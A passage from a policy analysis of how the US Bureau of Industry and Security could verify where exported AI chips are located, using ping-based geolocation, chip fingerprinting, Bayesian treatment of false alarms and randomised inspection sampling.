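A 79 km circle around a landmark in Hanoi would stop short of the Chinese border, but a 298 km circle would reach well into Guangxi.

Another of their tests, on a machine in Sofia, used only 30 landmarks. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The measurements ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik, so Alpay and Alpay needed other network records to support the claim that the machine was in Bulgaria.

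Other research gives a similar range. The IAPS design cites a European study that was accurate to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and a US study with similar accuracy using 450. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to identify the country in most places, but not a specific building in a city.

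These results mostly show what timing can do when nobody interferes. In the B200 test, the RIPE devices also timed the server's network connection rather than a reply signed by the chip, so the test is good evidence of where the server was but weaker evidence of which chip was in it.

### Satellite positioning and network addresses

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* proposes that location data should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. For export enforcement, this roughly means that BIS can check a chip's location without trusting the chip's owner, that the location is precise enough to identify the country, that the measurement resists tampering, and that BIS can get a new one whenever it needs to. Measuring to the nearest 50 km can be precise enough for this purpose, although a phone can find its position to within a few metres.

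Satellite positioning is accurate but does poorly on the other criteria. A GPS receiver calculates its own position and reports it, so BIS would have to trust the receiver and whoever controls it. Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no proof of where they came from and, according to AI Frontiers, often fail to get through the walls of a data centre. A roof antenna would fix reception, but it would measure the location of the roof, and somebody would still have to show that the chip was underneath it.

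IP addresses are easier to collect. Every machine on the internet communicates through one, and commercial databases list a probable location for each address. But the address belongs to a network connection, so the owner can give a chip a new address without moving it. A database may also list the provider's head office instead of the data centre.

| Method | Verifiable | Accurate | Secure | Repeatable |
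|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | No, BIS has to trust the receiver's report | About 3 to 100 m in good conditions, but unreliable indoors | Weak with ordinary civilian signals | Yes, if the antenna has a clear view of the sky |
| Network address | Partly, since anyone can look it up | Varies from the right city to the wrong country | Weak, because nothing ties the address to the chip | Yes, but database entries go out of date |
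| Ping-based verification | Yes, if the chip signs the reply and BIS trusts the landmark | Tens to hundreds of kilometres | Depends on the keys, landmarks and network paths | Yes, while the chip is on and connected |

The other methods could still supplement ping-based checks. Alpay and Alpay used network records to support their vague result in Sofia. Galileo, Europe's satellite positioning system, offers authenticated signals. IAPS suggests using them at data centres near borders if the owners agree to install antennas.

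### The H100 prototype and Fleet Intelligence

Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful prototype of ping-based verification for the H100, but they call it rudimentary and give no accuracy figures. It is a demonstration, and no owner is required to use it. Still, it suggests that chips already in data centres could support this verification with new software alone, as IAPS predicted in 2024.

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's own tool, is much further along. Nvidia first presented it in December 2025 as an optional service for data centre operators to monitor chip performance, which could also give a chip's rough location. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, an Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The official said the results would be "on par with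 what other internet-based services can provide", which doesn't commit Nvidia to any particular accuracy.

Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026 at no charge. The operator installs a small program on each server, which sends Nvidia data on power use, temperature, workload and faults. The program also collects signed evidence from each chip about its identity and firmware, and Nvidia checks this evidence daily or on demand. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that outsiders can see what it collects.

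Fleet Intelligence runs on three generations of data centre chips: Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin. Attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the service can monitor Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200 but can't use attestation to confirm which chip it is monitoring. This is a serious gap for export enforcement, because many smuggled chips are probably older than Blackwell. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia was exploring options for older hardware.

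Nvidia's May description doesn't explain how the service determines a location. Operators can group their servers by site when they enrol them, but those labels are just another declaration by the operator. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system uses server data and communication delays. It matters whether Nvidia times a reply signed by the chip itself. If it instead times an ordinary message from the monitoring program and checks the chip's identity separately, the delay shows where the program is running, and Nvidia still has to establish that the chip is in the same place.

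On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which has been optional so far. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and Megaspeed is one of them. The operators will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a reported rule requiring cloud providers to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

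Customers may have their own reasons to accept the tool. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American firm with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt it if that helped customers get approval for chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He was less happy about the extra compliance work the new US licensing rules had created for honest buyers.

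Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 chips, but Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Enrollment has been voluntary until now, so the chips covered probably belong mostly to operators with little to hide.

Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. His written testimony doesn't mention any smuggled chips found with the tool, and neither the May description nor the November announcement gives an error rate for its location estimates. The public evidence shows that Nvidia can monitor many chips, but not yet how well it can tell that one of them has crossed a border.

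### When a check can't work

A chip can reply only when it is installed, switched on and connected to a network. Location checks therefore couldn't have tracked the pallets stolen in Oakland as they were driven away, and they wouldn't find the H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. A chip may also fail to reply because its owner has disconnected it for maintenance or security, so a missing reply needs a separate investigation.

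Locating even an installed chip may require its owner's help. Firewalls normally block unexpected signals from outside, so the owner has to let the landmarks' messages through. Like an inspection, a check shows only where the chip was at that moment, so the landmarks would have to repeat it often.

The landmarks have to be trustworthy too. In the B200 test, a 169th device reported a reply faster than was physically possible from its registered location. The registered location was presumably wrong, and Alpay and Alpay discarded the reading because it conflicted with all the others. With only two or three landmarks, such an error would be harder to spot and could make a chip appear to be in the wrong country.

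Network paths also change when providers lay new cables, reroute traffic or suffer outages, so a calibration from January may be misleading by June. Some owners will try to deceive the system as well, and IAPS doesn't expect current methods to stop every well-resourced attempt.

### Fingerprinting the chip itself

The location check also depends on the key staying secret. If somebody extracted it, a valid signature would no longer prove that the right chip had replied. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, proposes identifying chips by tiny physical differences that arise during manufacturing.

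Their software makes the many small processors on a chip race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs slightly from chip to chip, even among chips of the same model, and the software records the order over many races to form a fingerprint. The order also depends on a number supplied by the verifier, called a seed. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many seeds. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of those seeds and compare the new fingerprint with the recorded one. It would use a different seed each time so that nobody could pass the check by resending an old answer.

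Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200s, using two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip, for 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs as the recorded fingerprints and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match from two runs.

The test was promising but very small. Even the perfect score has a 95% confidence interval reaching down to 98.5%. If single runs had the same 1.2% error rate across 100,000 chips, each round of checks would misidentify about 1,200 of them. The real rate could be higher, since a larger group would contain more chips with similar fingerprints. Tee and Happel say the method needs tests with more chips and seeds, and more recorded fingerprints per chip.

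They also don't yet know whether a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts and changes in temperature. Alpay and Alpay found some encouraging evidence using a different fingerprint, based on how long each part of a chip takes to reach its memory. This fingerprint barely changed during six hours of heavy use on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics chip. But they compared that chip only with a different model, so their results provide little evidence about whether the fingerprint can tell two H200s apart. Six hours is also very short compared with the years a chip spends in a data centre.

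Timing may be an even harder problem. Each of Tee and Happel's runs took about 2.9 seconds, which a landmark would have to subtract from the total delay to find the signal's travel time. If the running time varied by 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 ms, or about 2,900 km, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Hainan. Either the fingerprint would have to take almost exactly the same time on every run, or the landmark would need a separate, faster exchange to measure distance and a way to prove that both replies came from the same chip.

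## Separating diverted chips from false alarms

Once BIS has a measurement and a registry entry for the same chip, it can compare them and put the chip into one of three groups.

A chip is "confirmed where expected" if its signed replies arrive fast enough to place it in the country that the registry lists, and "confirmed elsewhere" if a fast reply places it somewhere else. Suppose the registry lists a chip in Singapore, but the chip replies to a landmark in Jakarta within 2 ms. It must be within 200 km of Jakarta, and Singapore is almost 900 km away. All other chips are "unconfirmed", whether they didn't reply or replied too slowly to rule anything out. BIS would receive a flag for every chip that is unconfirmed or confirmed elsewhere.

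IAPS lists several kinds of chips that should make a regulator suspicious. Some have never reported a location, or have stopped reporting one. Others have a location that nobody can estimate accurately, or one that makes no sense, such as the middle of the Pacific. A reading like that must be wrong and doesn't reveal where the chip is, so the chip's location is unconfirmed too.

Most chips diverted to China would be unconfirmed too, because few would be close enough to a landmark to locate. A smuggled chip in China will usually respond slowly or not at all, but so will a lawful chip in Malaysia behind a badly configured firewall.

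Tim Fist, director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that even sorting chips by country would help a great deal. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), he says that "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once the chips are overseas. Location checks would separate chips that very probably haven't been smuggled from those that deserve a closer look.

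Fist argues that BIS can make progress without knowing where the unconfirmed chips are, as long as it can safely stop worrying about most of the confirmed ones. But some confirmations will be wrong. A smuggler could lease dark fibre, unused cable that gives a signal a more direct private route, to make a chip seem closer than it is. This can defeat a distance limit based on typical network delays, but not one based on the basic formula, which already assumes a direct route. Hacking the landmarks could defeat both. IAPS cites a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km.

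### Innocent explanations for a flag

Many flagged chips would be lawful. The table lists common innocent causes and the evidence that would settle each one.

| Innocent cause | What the location check finds | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | No reply, or a reply from a repair centre | The manufacturer's return record and the replacement chip's identifier |
| Resale or move with late paperwork | A valid reply from an unlisted place | The invoice, the delivery record and a fresh check against the new address |
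| Power or network outage | Many chips at one site stop replying together | The internet provider's outage log and a repeat check when service returns |
| Firewall | Working chips never reply to the landmarks | The firewall settings and a supervised test |
| Isolated network | No reply at any time | An on-site audit |
| Retirement | The chip stops replying permanently | Confirmation of destruction from an approved recycler |
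| Indirect internet route | Valid but slow replies | A trace of the route and a test from a closer landmark |
| Landmark with the wrong registered location | Many chips seem to be in the wrong place | Measurements from other landmarks |
| Storage before installation | The chip has never replied | Warehouse records and a video check of serial numbers |

The notices that CNAS (2025) proposed for re-exports and changes of ownership would resolve many of the flags raised by resales. Some data centres deliberately have no outside connection, so they need a different arrangement. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends a bill that would require location verification for exported AI chips, says these sites could comply through on-site audits or certification by an American company that controls the chips.

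Documents can be forged, so some flags will need a physical check. Avellar and Grunewald suggest finding anomalies with ping-based checks, then following up by video or in person. In a video walkthrough, an auditor tells the data centre's staff which racks to open and asks them to hold up a code. These requests make it harder to pass off an old or AI-generated recording as live.

BIS could also ask the owner to send in specific chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Meeting this deadline is meant to show that the chips were already in the country. A smuggler might still fly one chip back from China in time, so asking for several chips from different servers would provide stronger evidence.

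Repairs probably cause few false alarms. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of a million chips would need about 4,500 replacements a year. If it took two weeks to replace each chip and update the registry, about 170 chips would be awaiting an update at any time, or less than 0.02% of the fleet. The study's rate is rough because it reflects only about five replacements a year, but even ten times as many repairs would leave less than 0.2% of the fleet awaiting an update.

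Slow replies are a much bigger problem. After experiments with real network delays, IAPS thought a strict limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum might fail to confirm nearby chips more than half the time. Better calibration and closer landmarks would help, but some delay comes from the server itself. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on using mobile networks to verify chips, points out that each reply passes through the server's operating system, drivers and network card before it reaches the internet. These steps make the timing less consistent, so the verifier has to allow extra time.

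That extra time makes the test less strict. In the earlier Hanoi example, a reply had to arrive within 1.3 ms to rule out China. With a 3 ms limit, more chips that haven't been diverted would pass, but so could a chip 300 km away, well inside Guangxi.

A very slow reply might also be a sign of tampering. AI Frontiers notes that an owner who deliberately delays replies could make the range of possible locations suspiciously large, perhaps covering the whole world. But indirect internet routes can have the same effect, and IAPS says it would be very hard to tell the two causes apart from the measurement alone. The most useful comparison would be with other machines in the same building that use the same internet provider. If those machines reply quickly, the owner would need to explain why the chip does not.

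### How many flags would be true

Even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones, because there are far more lawful chips than diverted ones. The example below uses illustrative rates that nobody has measured.

Suppose BIS is checking 1,000,000 chips, of which smugglers have diverted 20,000. The system flags 90% of the diverted chips, or 18,000. It also wrongly flags 3% of the 980,000 lawful chips, or 29,400. Bayes' rule gives the share of flags that are true:

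true share = diverted chips flagged ÷ all chips flagged

18,000 ÷ (18,000 + 29,400) = 38%

A flagged chip has a 38% chance of being diverted, compared with 2% for a chip picked at random, but 62% of the flagged chips are still lawful. Among the 952,600 chips without a flag, only 2,000, or about 0.2%, are diverted. This supports Fist's argument, because BIS could set aside the 95% of chips without a flag and still have nine-tenths of the diverted ones on its list.

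The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| Lawful chips wrongly flagged | False flags | All flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 980 | 18,980 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 4,900 | 22,900 | 79% |
| 1% | 9,800 | 27,800 | 65% |
| 3% | 29,400 | 47,400 | 38% |
| 10% | 98,000 | 116,000 | 16% |
| 50% | 490,000 | 508,000 | 4% |

If the system wrongly flagged 50% of lawful chips, roughly the failure rate that IAPS feared for the strictest test, a flag would be almost useless. Reducing false alarms would help much more than detecting more of the diverted chips. With 3% of lawful chips wrongly flagged, catching all 20,000 diverted chips would raise the share of flagged chips that had actually been diverted only from 38% to 40%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would raise it to 65%.

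The share of flags that are true also depends on how many chips smugglers have diverted. CNAS (2023) simulated several smuggling scenarios, and the highest result implied that about 4% of the AI chips produced worldwide in 2025 could be smuggled to China. If 4% of chips were diverted instead of the 2% in the example, 56% of flags would be true, but if 0.5% were diverted, only 13% would be. The CNAS figure is an old forecast of what smugglers might manage, so the actual share of chips diverted remains uncertain.

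The worldwide average rate of diversion may also be wrong for a particular customer. If BIS had good reason to think that one in five chips sold to a certain group of new cloud companies had been diverted, 88% of the flags in that group would be true. A missing reply from a long-established operator with a good record would be much less likely to mean that a chip had been diverted.

Repeating the checks, as in the IAPS design, would remove some false alarms. If lawful chips failed each check independently, while diverted chips kept failing because they were still in the wrong place, requiring two failures in a row would reduce the false-alarm rate from 3% to 0.09%, and 95% of flags would be true. But a firewall that blocks a landmark on Monday will probably block it again on Tuesday. If 2% of lawful chips failed every check for a lasting reason like this, and another 1% failed by chance,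 about 19,700 false flags would remain after the second check, and only 48% of flags would be true.

### Reading flags in groups

BIS could look for patterns across chips instead of assessing each one separately. IAPS expects that regulators would rather monitor groups of chips with something in common, such as the same buyer or shipping company.

Suppose the million chips went out in 1,000 shipments of 1,000. If 3% of lawful chips fail the check, a normal shipment will have about 30 failures. If those chips are scattered across different servers and most soon reply again, the likely cause is ordinary faults. If all 1,000 chips stop replying on the same day, the failures almost certainly have a common cause, which could be a diverted shipment or a cut cable.

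One broken connection can silence all 1,000 chips, so treating them as independent pieces of evidence would be a serious mistake. The calculated chance of 1,000 lawful chips failing together would then be 0.03 to the power of 1,000, which would make diversion look certain.

A better calculation counts whole shipments. Suppose smugglers have diverted 20 of 1,000 shipments, and 18 of those go silent. If 1% of the 980 lawful shipments also lose their connection, that adds about ten more. Around 64% of the silent shipments would then be diverted. BIS would also have about 28 leads instead of 47,400 separate flags, and a call to an internet provider might rule out several.

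Smaller groups of chips can fail together too. If a rack with 72 chips lost power, it would more than triple the usual number of flags in a shipment of 1,000. The software would need to use the registry's server and rack records to count the outage as one failure.

Comparing which chips stop replying together can narrow down the cause. If every owner's chips in a building stop replying, the building's power or network has probably failed. If only one owner's chips stop while its neighbours' chips keep replying through the same provider, an outage is less likely, although the owner may have changed its firewall. If that owner's chips in three countries all stop replying in the same week, a local fault can't explain it, but a company-wide software update could.

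The shipment records help show when the problem began. Chips that replied from Kuala Lumpur for eight months must have arrived there, so any diversion happened later. If none of the chips in a shipment has ever replied, someone may have diverted them before installation, or they may still be in their crates.

Grouping silent chips by reseller would help BIS detect smugglers who use many shell companies. Each company might have only 20 silent chips, too few to attract attention. But if 50 such companies all bought from the same reseller, BIS would see 1,000 silent chips linked to that reseller, which would be the obvious place to start investigating.

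Grouping could still miss a cloud company that sells only a few of its chips. Ten diverted chips would be hard to notice among 30 ordinary failures. Over several months, however, most of those 30 chips would start reporting again, while the ten diverted chips would not. BIS should therefore record which chips have stopped reporting as well as how many.

Megaspeed's apparent shortfall would have been much easier to spot. If all 136,000 of its imported chips had been part of such a system, a 3% failure rate would have produced about 4,000 flags. The 50,000 chips missing from its known sites could have produced more than ten times as many. But the chips would have failed to respond whether they were stored in a warehouse or being shipped to China, so BIS would still have needed to find out where they were.

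### When silence should count against an owner

If nothing happens when a chip stops replying, a smuggler can avoid the system by disconnecting the chip. Monitoring software such as Fleet Intelligence has the same weakness because, as *5G CATS* points out, the operator who installs it can also remove it.

The first version of the *Chip Security Act* (US House of Representatives, 2025) would have required licence holders to report a chip if they obtained "credible information" that it was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. An unanswered ping alone probably wouldn't count. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) says Congress was still negotiating the bill in mid-November as part of the annual defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose between ping-based checks, on-site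 audits and other methods. If the department chose audits for a site, that site's failure to answer pings wouldn't be a breach.

A chip's failure to reply should be treated as stronger evidence of diversion when the owner has agreed to keep the chip reachable and the registry lists no repair, sale or outage that would explain the missing replies. It should be treated as stronger evidence still if the chip has failed several checks while nearby chips kept replying, and the owner then ignores BIS's questions.

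A grace period would give temporary faults time to clear. Suppose 1,000 lawful chips lose their connection, and half of those still offline reconnect each day. After three days 125 would still be offline, and after a week only eight would be, so waiting a second week would remove at most eight more false alarms. The real recovery rate is unknown, and BIS would need to measure it before choosing a limit. About a week seems a sensible starting point for chips already installed.

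Chips in storage need a different rule, because they may sit there for months while a new data centre waits for power. A grace period that long would also give smugglers months to act. Instead, the owner could register the chips as stored, giving a warehouse address and an expected installation date, and BIS could ask to see some of them by video before then.

Longer gaps between checks also delay flags. With weekly checks and a one-week grace period, an owner could ship a chip just after it passed a check, and BIS might not get a flag for two weeks. By then the chip could easily be in China. Still, two weeks is much shorter than the six months that can pass between approved data centres' inventory reports.

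When the grace period ends, BIS could presume that the chip has been diverted unless the owner shows otherwise. The best argument for this is that the owner is usually best placed to know where the chip is, and an honest owner can often prove it with a short video call. There is also a precedent for putting the burden on owners. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an earlier BIS authorisation for National Validated End Users. To qualify, applicants had to be able to verify that their chips hadn't left the intended country, and BIS listed delay-based checks as one possible method.

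But in the example with a 3% false-alarm rate, presuming that each flagged chip had been diverted would be wrong 62% of the time. Owners in places with poor internet connections would be wrongly accused more often. Theft victims could also come under suspicion, since stolen chips go silent too. Tech Policy Press argues that the costs of tracking, including reporting false positives, would fall mainly on responsible American companies, while sophisticated smugglers would carry on much as before.

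The harm from wrongly presuming that a chip was diverted would depend on what BIS does next. IAPS discusses chips that would slow down or switch off after failing location checks, but says the system should be thoroughly tested first. In the example, switching off every flagged chip would disable 29,400 lawful chips to stop 18,000 diverted ones. CAIS Action Fund says the Chip Security Act couldn't be read as requiring a kill switch.

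A more limited presumption seems easier to defend. If chips failed to report their location for a week without explanation, BIS could require the owner to show them on video or send in a sample, and delay new shipments to that owner until it complied. An owner with a firewall problem would lose a few days, while one who had sold the chips to a buyer in Shanghai would have to get them back or explain why it couldn't produce them.

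## Choosing which sites to inspect

An owner that can't show its chips on video may need a visit, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't make many visits. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, all but 54 after the goods had shipped. The checks covered every kind of product BIS controls, so only some can have involved AI chips. Even if inspectors had used every check for AI chips and examined 50 chips each time, they would have seen 92,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported.

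BIS officers at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,600. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas (*FY27 BIS Budget*). Each official would average more than one check a week. Kessler also said that enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle".

The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for all of BIS in fiscal 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. The Office of Management and Budget describes this as an increase of $215 million over 2026. Enforcement would grow from 299 positions to 669, and the number of officials overseas from 25 to 65. At the same pace, 65 officials could make about 4,200 checks a year. Congress may not provide the full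 amount, since a bill summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give BIS $414.2 million.

If BIS already has more leads than it can follow, a system that adds leads won't help much unless it also shows which ones can wait.

### Ranking three sites

A sensible ranking needs four estimates for each site: the probability of diversion, the number of chips at stake, the cost of a visit, and the chance that evidence will disappear before a later visit. They fit together like this:

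expected diverted chips = probability of diversion × chips at stake

return on a visit = expected diverted chips ÷ officer-days needed

loss from waiting = expected diverted chips × chance that the evidence disappears

The three sites in this example are invented. Site A is a large data centre with a long-established owner. Many of the chips there stopped replying after the owner recently changed internet providers. Site B belongs to a new cloud company whose chips have never replied. Site C is a warehouse that a reseller rents by the month.

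| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent chips | 8,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Probability of diversion | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Expected diverted chips | 400 | 800 | 300 |
| Officer-days needed | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Expected diverted chips per officer-day | 80 | 100 | 150 |
| Chance that evidence disappears within a month | 5% | 20% | 70% |
| Expected loss from waiting a month | 20 chips | 160 chips | 210 chips |

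With ten officer-days available this month, BIS should inspect site C first and then site B. The site with the most chips that aren't reporting comes last, because a network problem is the likely cause and it would be hard to empty a building that size unnoticed.

The example assumes that a site has diverted either all its silent chips or none, and that a visit always reveals which. The ranking also depends heavily on the probabilities. If BIS thought A had a 15% chance of diversion instead of 5%, the expected number of diverted chips there would be 1,200, or 240 per officer-day, and A would move from last place to first. A phone call to A's internet provider might settle the question in an hour, so BIS should make quick enquiries like that before sending officers.

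BIS should also pick some of its visits, perhaps one in ten, by lottery from all known sites, including those with no flags. If the lottery visits uncovered diversion as often as the ranked ones did, BIS would know that its ranking was no better than chance. Over time, the lottery visits would also let BIS measure the rate of diversion instead of guessing it.

BIS could miss smuggled chips if it inspected only the addresses in its registry, since a smuggler has no reason to register the warehouse where the chips really are. Avellar and Grunewald point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early reliance on routine inspections of individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began using a broad range of information about each country to plan its inspections.

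### How BIS has chosen sites

BIS hasn't been ranking sites this systematically. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined end-use checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Staff chose the sites mostly by hand, working with spreadsheets and millions of shipping records. BIS has a guideline for picking high-risk transactions, but most of the specialists the auditors interviewed didn't know about it or didn't use it. One searched the past 12 months of transactions, and another went back as far as five years. None of them did a risk assessment or kept records of the analysis behind their choices.

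These cases did not involve chips, and BIS may have changed its methods since. But the search window would matter just as much for chips. A 12-month search today would leave out everything Megaspeed had imported by November 2025.

Inspectors made 676 of these checks. They rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable, and marked 94 "unverified" because they couldn't complete the check, such as when they couldn't find the business or get into the building. The 80% favourable rate could mean that most of the buyers were honest, or that the specialists kept choosing the wrong buyers to check. Visiting some buyers chosen at random would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

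The audit also found that specialists didn't always open an investigative lead after an unfavourable check. Location data won't fix that.

### Adding trade and ownership records

A chip that isn't reporting its location gives BIS little idea of who might have moved it, but public records sometimes provide clues. In a C4ADS study published in September 2026, Kondi combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to look for restricted chips reaching China.

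The government records showed that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. This is a tiny share of the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably brought in, but a purchase record can identify both a buyer and a supplier. If that supplier were connected to a reseller in Malaysia, BIS would have good reason to look at the reseller's silent chips first.

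The 50 diverted shipments in the trade data averaged about $268,000. At the roughly $30,000 a chip that the universities paid, that would buy about nine chips, or little more than one typical server. Trade data can still help with a larger case if the dates fit, for example if a company's chips stop reporting their locations in March and customs records show the company shipping servers to Hong Kong in April.

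Ownership records can connect sites that look unrelated, as can grouping silent chips by reseller. If one person controls ten small companies, BIS should treat their silent chips as a single lead. Kondi used corporate records to trace Megaspeed's owners.

Bayes' rule, which gave the share of true flags earlier, can also show how much a record should change a site's ranking:

new odds = old odds × (how often diverting sites have such a record ÷ how often lawful sites do)

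Suppose a site has a 10% probability of diversion, or odds of 1 to 9, because a group of its chips has gone silent. BIS then finds records showing that the owner shipped servers to Hong Kong. If such records exist for 30% of diverting sites and 2% of lawful ones, the odds rise fifteenfold to 15 to 9, a probability of about 63%. If BIS also finds a hidden Chinese owner, which 40% of diverting sites and 10% of lawful ones might have, the probability rises to 87%.

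That last figure is too high if the two records overlap. A hidden Chinese owner may be the reason for the Hong Kong shipment, and BIS would then be counting much of the same evidence twice. The rates are also invented, and BIS would need results from past inspections to estimate the real ones.

Finding no record is much weaker evidence. In the same example, finding no Hong Kong shipment would lower the probability of diversion only from 10% to about 7%, because most diverting sites wouldn't have such a record either.

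### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to look at every chip. Suppose a share f of a site's chips is missing. A chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − f, so n chips picked at random are all present with probability of about (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one missing is therefore:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% are missing, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If 1% are missing, it takes 299.

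| Share of chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one missing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of a site hardly affects how many checks are needed. Fifty-nine checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 2,000, and slightly better for a very small site, because each check covers a larger share of the chips. At a site with 200 chips, ten of them missing, 59 checks would have a 97% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

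A site's size matters if BIS cares about the number of missing chips rather than the share. A hundred missing chips are 5% of a site with 2,000 but only 0.1% of a site with 100,000, where inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding one missing. If inspectors look for 59 randomly chosen chips at a site that should have 20,000 and find them all, they can be 95% confident that less than about 5% are missing, but that could still be almost 1,000 chips.

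Megaspeed would have been an easy case. If the apparent shortfall of 50,000 chips was real, about 37% of its imports were missing, and a random sample of seven serial numbers would have had a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. BIS could have made such a small request by phone if it had the serial numbers of everything Megaspeed had bought.

The formula works only if inspectors pick serial numbers from the list of chips that should be on site and then ask to see those chips. Inspectors who instead pick chips from the racks will select only chips that are present.

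Chips also tend to go missing a whole server at a time. If someone has taken 5% of the servers, checking all 64 chips in eight servers gives only a 34% chance of finding a missing server, because checking every chip in a server reveals little more than checking one. Checking one chip in each of 59 different servers raises the chance to 95%.

One missing chip doesn't prove diversion. A lawful site might have 0.2% of its chips away for repair, and a sample of 299 would then include at least one of them about 45% of the time. The inspector should ask for the repair record and, if there isn't one, take a larger sample.

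### Random selection and short notice

An owner who knows in advance which chips BIS will ask for can make sure those chips are there. If a company has sold 5% of its chips and can steer inspectors towards the other 95%, the chance of finding a missing chip falls from 95% to zero, however many chips they examine. So BIS should draw the sample itself and reveal it as late as possible, ideally once the inspectors are in the building.

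Predictable inspection dates cause the same problem. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, criticises the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act for listing "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at very short notice. A site could therefore prepare for the auditors. If inspections happened every January, a company could lend its chips to a buyer in February and have most of a year to get them back before the next one. If each month instead carried a one-in-twelve chance of inspection, BIS would make the same number of visits on average, and a company whose chips were away for six months would have a 41% chance of being inspected while they were gone.

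Surprise is harder to achieve abroad, where American officials can't enter a data centre unannounced. According to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both before a check, and its officers arrange the visit with the embassy and the host government. BIS could still keep some surprise by agreeing with the host government on a period of several weeks for the visit, telling the company a day ahead, and handing over the serial numbers on arrival.

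The chance of a visit can still depend on risk. BIS might give the most suspicious sites a one-in-four chance each month and the least suspicious a one-in-fifty chance. No owner should have a zero chance, because smugglers would then try to learn what makes a site look safe and copy it.

### Visits, cameras and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare several ways of checking a sample. They rate a method "high" if it would be hard to evade for a range of smugglers, including well-funded groups with government ties. They based these ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise includes a stricter assessment, in which physical visits are the only inspection method CSET reviewed that meets all four of CSET's criteria for location data.

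| Method | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | Meets all of CSET's criteria | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | High | Yes | Takes the most staff time and needs access to the building |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | No | Somebody may replace the feed with AI-generated video |
| Video walkthrough | Medium | No | The owner's staff hold the camera |
| Random return request | High | No | The owner may send a replica or a relabelled chip |

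Inspectors can handle the hardware during a visit, and Avellar and Grunewald want them to confirm that servers work and check labels for tampering. These precautions are based partly on the allegedly staged inspection in the Super Micro case. The company would send its inventory, rack map and the names of its representatives beforehand, and inspectors would check the representatives' credentials on arrival. Serial numbers are quick to read but can be forged, so a good compromise is to read them for the whole sample and collect a signed attestation from a few powered-on chips.

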